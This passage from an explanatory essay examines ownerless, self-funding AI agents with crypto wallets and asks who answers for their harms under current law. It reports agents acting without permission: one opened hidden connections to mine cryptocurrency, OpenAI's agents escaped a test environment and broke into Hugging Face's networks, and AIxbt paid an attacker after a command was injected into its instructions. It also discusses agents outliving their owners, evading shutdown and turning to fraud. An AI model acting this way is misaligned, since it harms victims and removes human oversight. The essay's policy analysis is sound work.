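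These builders hide the keys from the developer because people who issue tokens sometimes run off with the money. But this protects buyers only from the developer. Spore.fun's buyers, for example, lost out to snipers, whom an enclave cannot stop. One interviewee also said that AIs would not trick people as humans do, which is hard to accept because Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models.

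Some interviewees doubted that the agents were independent at all. A manager at a crypto finance company pointed out that the models run outside the blockchain and that the agents deal with people on centralised platforms. A developer at a games studio said most agents would collapse if someone cut off their data or their access to outside services.

One developer said their team had not launched the token associated with its agent but controlled whether the agent kept running, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". This is the developer's reading of the law, not a court's, and it bases responsibility on the power to stop the agent. Another interviewee wanted to separate agents from their owners and make ownership revocable, but conceded that this would give hackers an opening.

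### Many suppliers, and nobody responsible

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong ask who can step in when an agent has to be stopped. They divide the technology beneath an agent into layers and find that each layer's operator has a good reason not to answer for what happens above it. A cable company carries encrypted traffic that it cannot read. The computers that maintain a blockchain process every valid transaction, whatever its purpose. Someone who rents out a machine cannot see into the enclave, and the chip's maker has no remote access to it. Hu and Rong conclude that responsibility disappears as one moves up the layers to the agent itself, which nobody can sue.

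They make a good case against blaming suppliers for everything an agent does, but it is less clear that nobody is left to blame. They compare cable companies to highway authorities, which do not answer for where people drive. Drivers still answer for their own driving, though, so by the same reasoning the person who launched the agent could answer for it. A court that knows which machine an agent runs on could also order the host to switch it off. This becomes much harder when copies run on many machines in several countries, the situation that worries Hu and Rong most.

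Their leading example, Spore.fun, does not fit the description. They write that even its developers could not terminate the agents, but a developer had told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch.

Hu and Rong suggest that money may still give people some influence over agents they cannot control directly, because the agents need people to buy their tokens and supply computing. The need for money has been a strong constraint so far. Several agents on The Graveyard's list stopped because they had used up their budgets, without any regulator's involvement.

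### Agents that outlive their owners

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how a profitable agent can end up without oversight. At first, its owner holds the keys and sets the goal, and the agent pays its own bills and hands over the surplus. If the owner dies or loses the keys, or the group that owns the agent stops meeting, the agent keeps trading, but nobody checks whether its behaviour has changed. Over time, it may pursue whatever brings in money instead of what the owner wanted. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, like domestic animals that have gone wild.

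The paper is a work of speculative design about an invented Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a public body.

Hu and Fangting look for ways to defeat their own rule. A thief could fake a living owner's death and inherit the agent. Automatic inheritance could also give someone a reason to kill the owner. The agent might buy a false human identity, name that identity as its heir and so inherit itself. Preventing each of these attacks requires more checks by registrars, witnesses or courts, the kinds of institution that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

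They also claim that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but never dies, and that anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. This is true of the picture-selling contracts, but an agent on a rented server may lose its memory and its only key when the rent goes unpaid.

An agent with two years' savings could easily outlast its owner, and the owner's family might not know it exists. Ordinary estate planning may be part of the remedy. ERC-7878, an Ethereum proposal, would let people record a will for their tokens and appoint executors, but an heir to an agent would also need to know how to supervise it or shut it down.

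### Harm that nobody can undo

Marino and Juels imagine a person who tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings in any way it likes. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but the victims cannot get their money back from the blockchain. The contract may keep taking money from new victims even if someone stops the agent. If nobody can connect the agent's address to a person, the victims have nobody to sue.

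The real incidents they list are less serious. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of an intended $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 in ether after the attacker inserted a command into its instructions. Both agents lost money from their own wallets. The incidents show how costly an irreversible payment can be, but they are not examples of strangers left without a remedy.

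Marino and Juels accept that these can reasonably be seen as familiar crypto crimes and accidents with a new culprit, but argue that agents can act on a much larger scale than people and may pursue goals their makers never intended. They also acknowledge that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and that the Ethereum community once reversed a theft. A victim's chance of recovering the money therefore depends heavily on which currency the agent used and where it tried to spend the money.

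### When crime pays better

An agent might also turn to crime because it needs the income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for earning money may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI policy, predicts that competition among agents will push down the price of online gig work until it barely covers their costs, while crime will sometimes offer much higher margins.

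Most x402 sellers earn very little, which fits the first half of that prediction, but there is less evidence for the second half. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. This shows that an agent can take resources without permission, but not that it was trying to pay its own bills. The published accounts of Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and the Automaton describe no agent that turned to crime to stay running. TENNET did give hosting companies false personal details, but its student developers had programmed it to.

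The Automaton's constitution requires honest work. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that such rules are least reliable when an agent is about to run out of money. Words like "harm" and "deception" take judgement to apply, and an agent under pressure may interpret them in its own favour. Qu and colleagues expect good alignment training to reduce this risk but not remove it. The Automaton's creator has the right to inspect its records but no duty to step in, so nobody is required to watch for this.

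### Losing influence gradually

COAI Research raises a broader worry, based on work by Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If agents do the work and buy from one another, that need weakens. People could then lose influence over the economy and politics even if no agent broke the law.

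Supporters of free markets might reply that an agent has to please its customers or run out of money. COAI Research answers that this protects people only as long as the customers are people. That is sound, but a market whose customers are not people is a long way off. By Hodge's estimate, AI agents still spend less through x402 each month than many small shops take in. COAI Research concedes that current versions of the Automaton probably cannot do serious harm. It is concerned about what would happen if many capable agents adopted the same design.

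Vitalik Buterin raised a related objection in a reply to Wen on 19 February 2026. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, he wrote that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world and, for now, means producing "slop" instead of solving useful problems for people. The agents in The Graveyard that built services nobody wanted are examples. In one of the talks that Hu and colleagues analysed, Buterin said he preferred AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

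Supporters of the Automaton, according to the article on MEXC, accept that it is immature but think the experiment deserves encouragement. Wen's argument that public development is safer has some merit, since small trials let outsiders find faults while little money is at stake. But anyone can copy published code, and the Hyperdimensional essay describes meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release groups of ownerless agents.

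Some builders have proposed safeguards. One interviewee in *Trustless Autonomy* suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Marino and Juels recommend spending limits and wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's. These would prevent many expensive mistakes, perhaps including Lobstar Wilde's. They would also give a person some control over the agent's money, which would weaken a builder's claim that the agent has no owner.

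### What the law can do now

Under current US law, an agent with a wallet cannot bear legal responsibility, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The lawyer Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, sees this as the central problem, because agents can move money without becoming answerable for what they do. Responsibility has to fall on people or companies, but it is often unclear which ones. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open."

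In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable. Qu and colleagues cite it as an example of courts looking to developers, not software, for responsibility. That approach helps only where there is a known company.

In the second case, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test environment and got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's approval. They were still running on OpenAI's computers, so their ownership was clear. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that this kind of liability does not cover agents with no owner. Neither case settles who answers for an agent whose developer has given up control.

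One proposal is to give agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, without granting them human rights. As Qu and colleagues describe it, a court could fine an agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or put up a bond. A victim could still sue the agent after its developer had disappeared.

Most agents have very little money to pay fines or damages. A court that fined Fortune Cat could have collected at most $7.61 in credits, if Conway agreed to refund them. Developers could also deliberately keep their agents' balances low to limit what victims can recover. Suppose someone starts 100 agents, leaves $50 in each wallet and takes out the profits every week. If one agent does $100,000 of damage and the law treats that agent as solely responsible, the victim gets no more than $50.

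For this reason, Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds but keep people liable if they materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. Continued liability is the more important part, because legal personality by itself adds little money for victims, and a compulsory bond would help only if someone paid for it. Whoever paid would probably want some control over the agent, and so would become something like its owner.

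Continued liability cannot deter a developer whom nobody can identify, and it becomes harder to apply as an agent's descendants change. If a fifth-generation agent has rewritten its code and found a new way to earn money, a victim may struggle to prove that the original developer caused the harm. Making anyone who releases a self-copying agent responsible for all its descendants would avoid this problem, but it could punish people for harm they could not have foreseen.

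Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents because it would keep law-abiding agents from legal work and push them towards crime. It proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier instead, so that authorities could freeze a criminal agent's assets and exclude it from legal markets. Rules could also restrict what lawful agents may do, such as buying houses or operating heavy machinery. This system gives an agent a reason to obey the law only if it can cover its costs through legal work, which few agents have done so far.

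COAI Research would go further. It proposes limiting the money and computing that one lineage can control and giving an outside authority the power to shut agents down, though it admits that this power would be hard to fit into a free democracy. Both plans depend on the companies that sell computing to agents. Conway Cloud was set up to serve agents without asking who is behind them, and an agent would have little reason to register if it could still buy from such a company.
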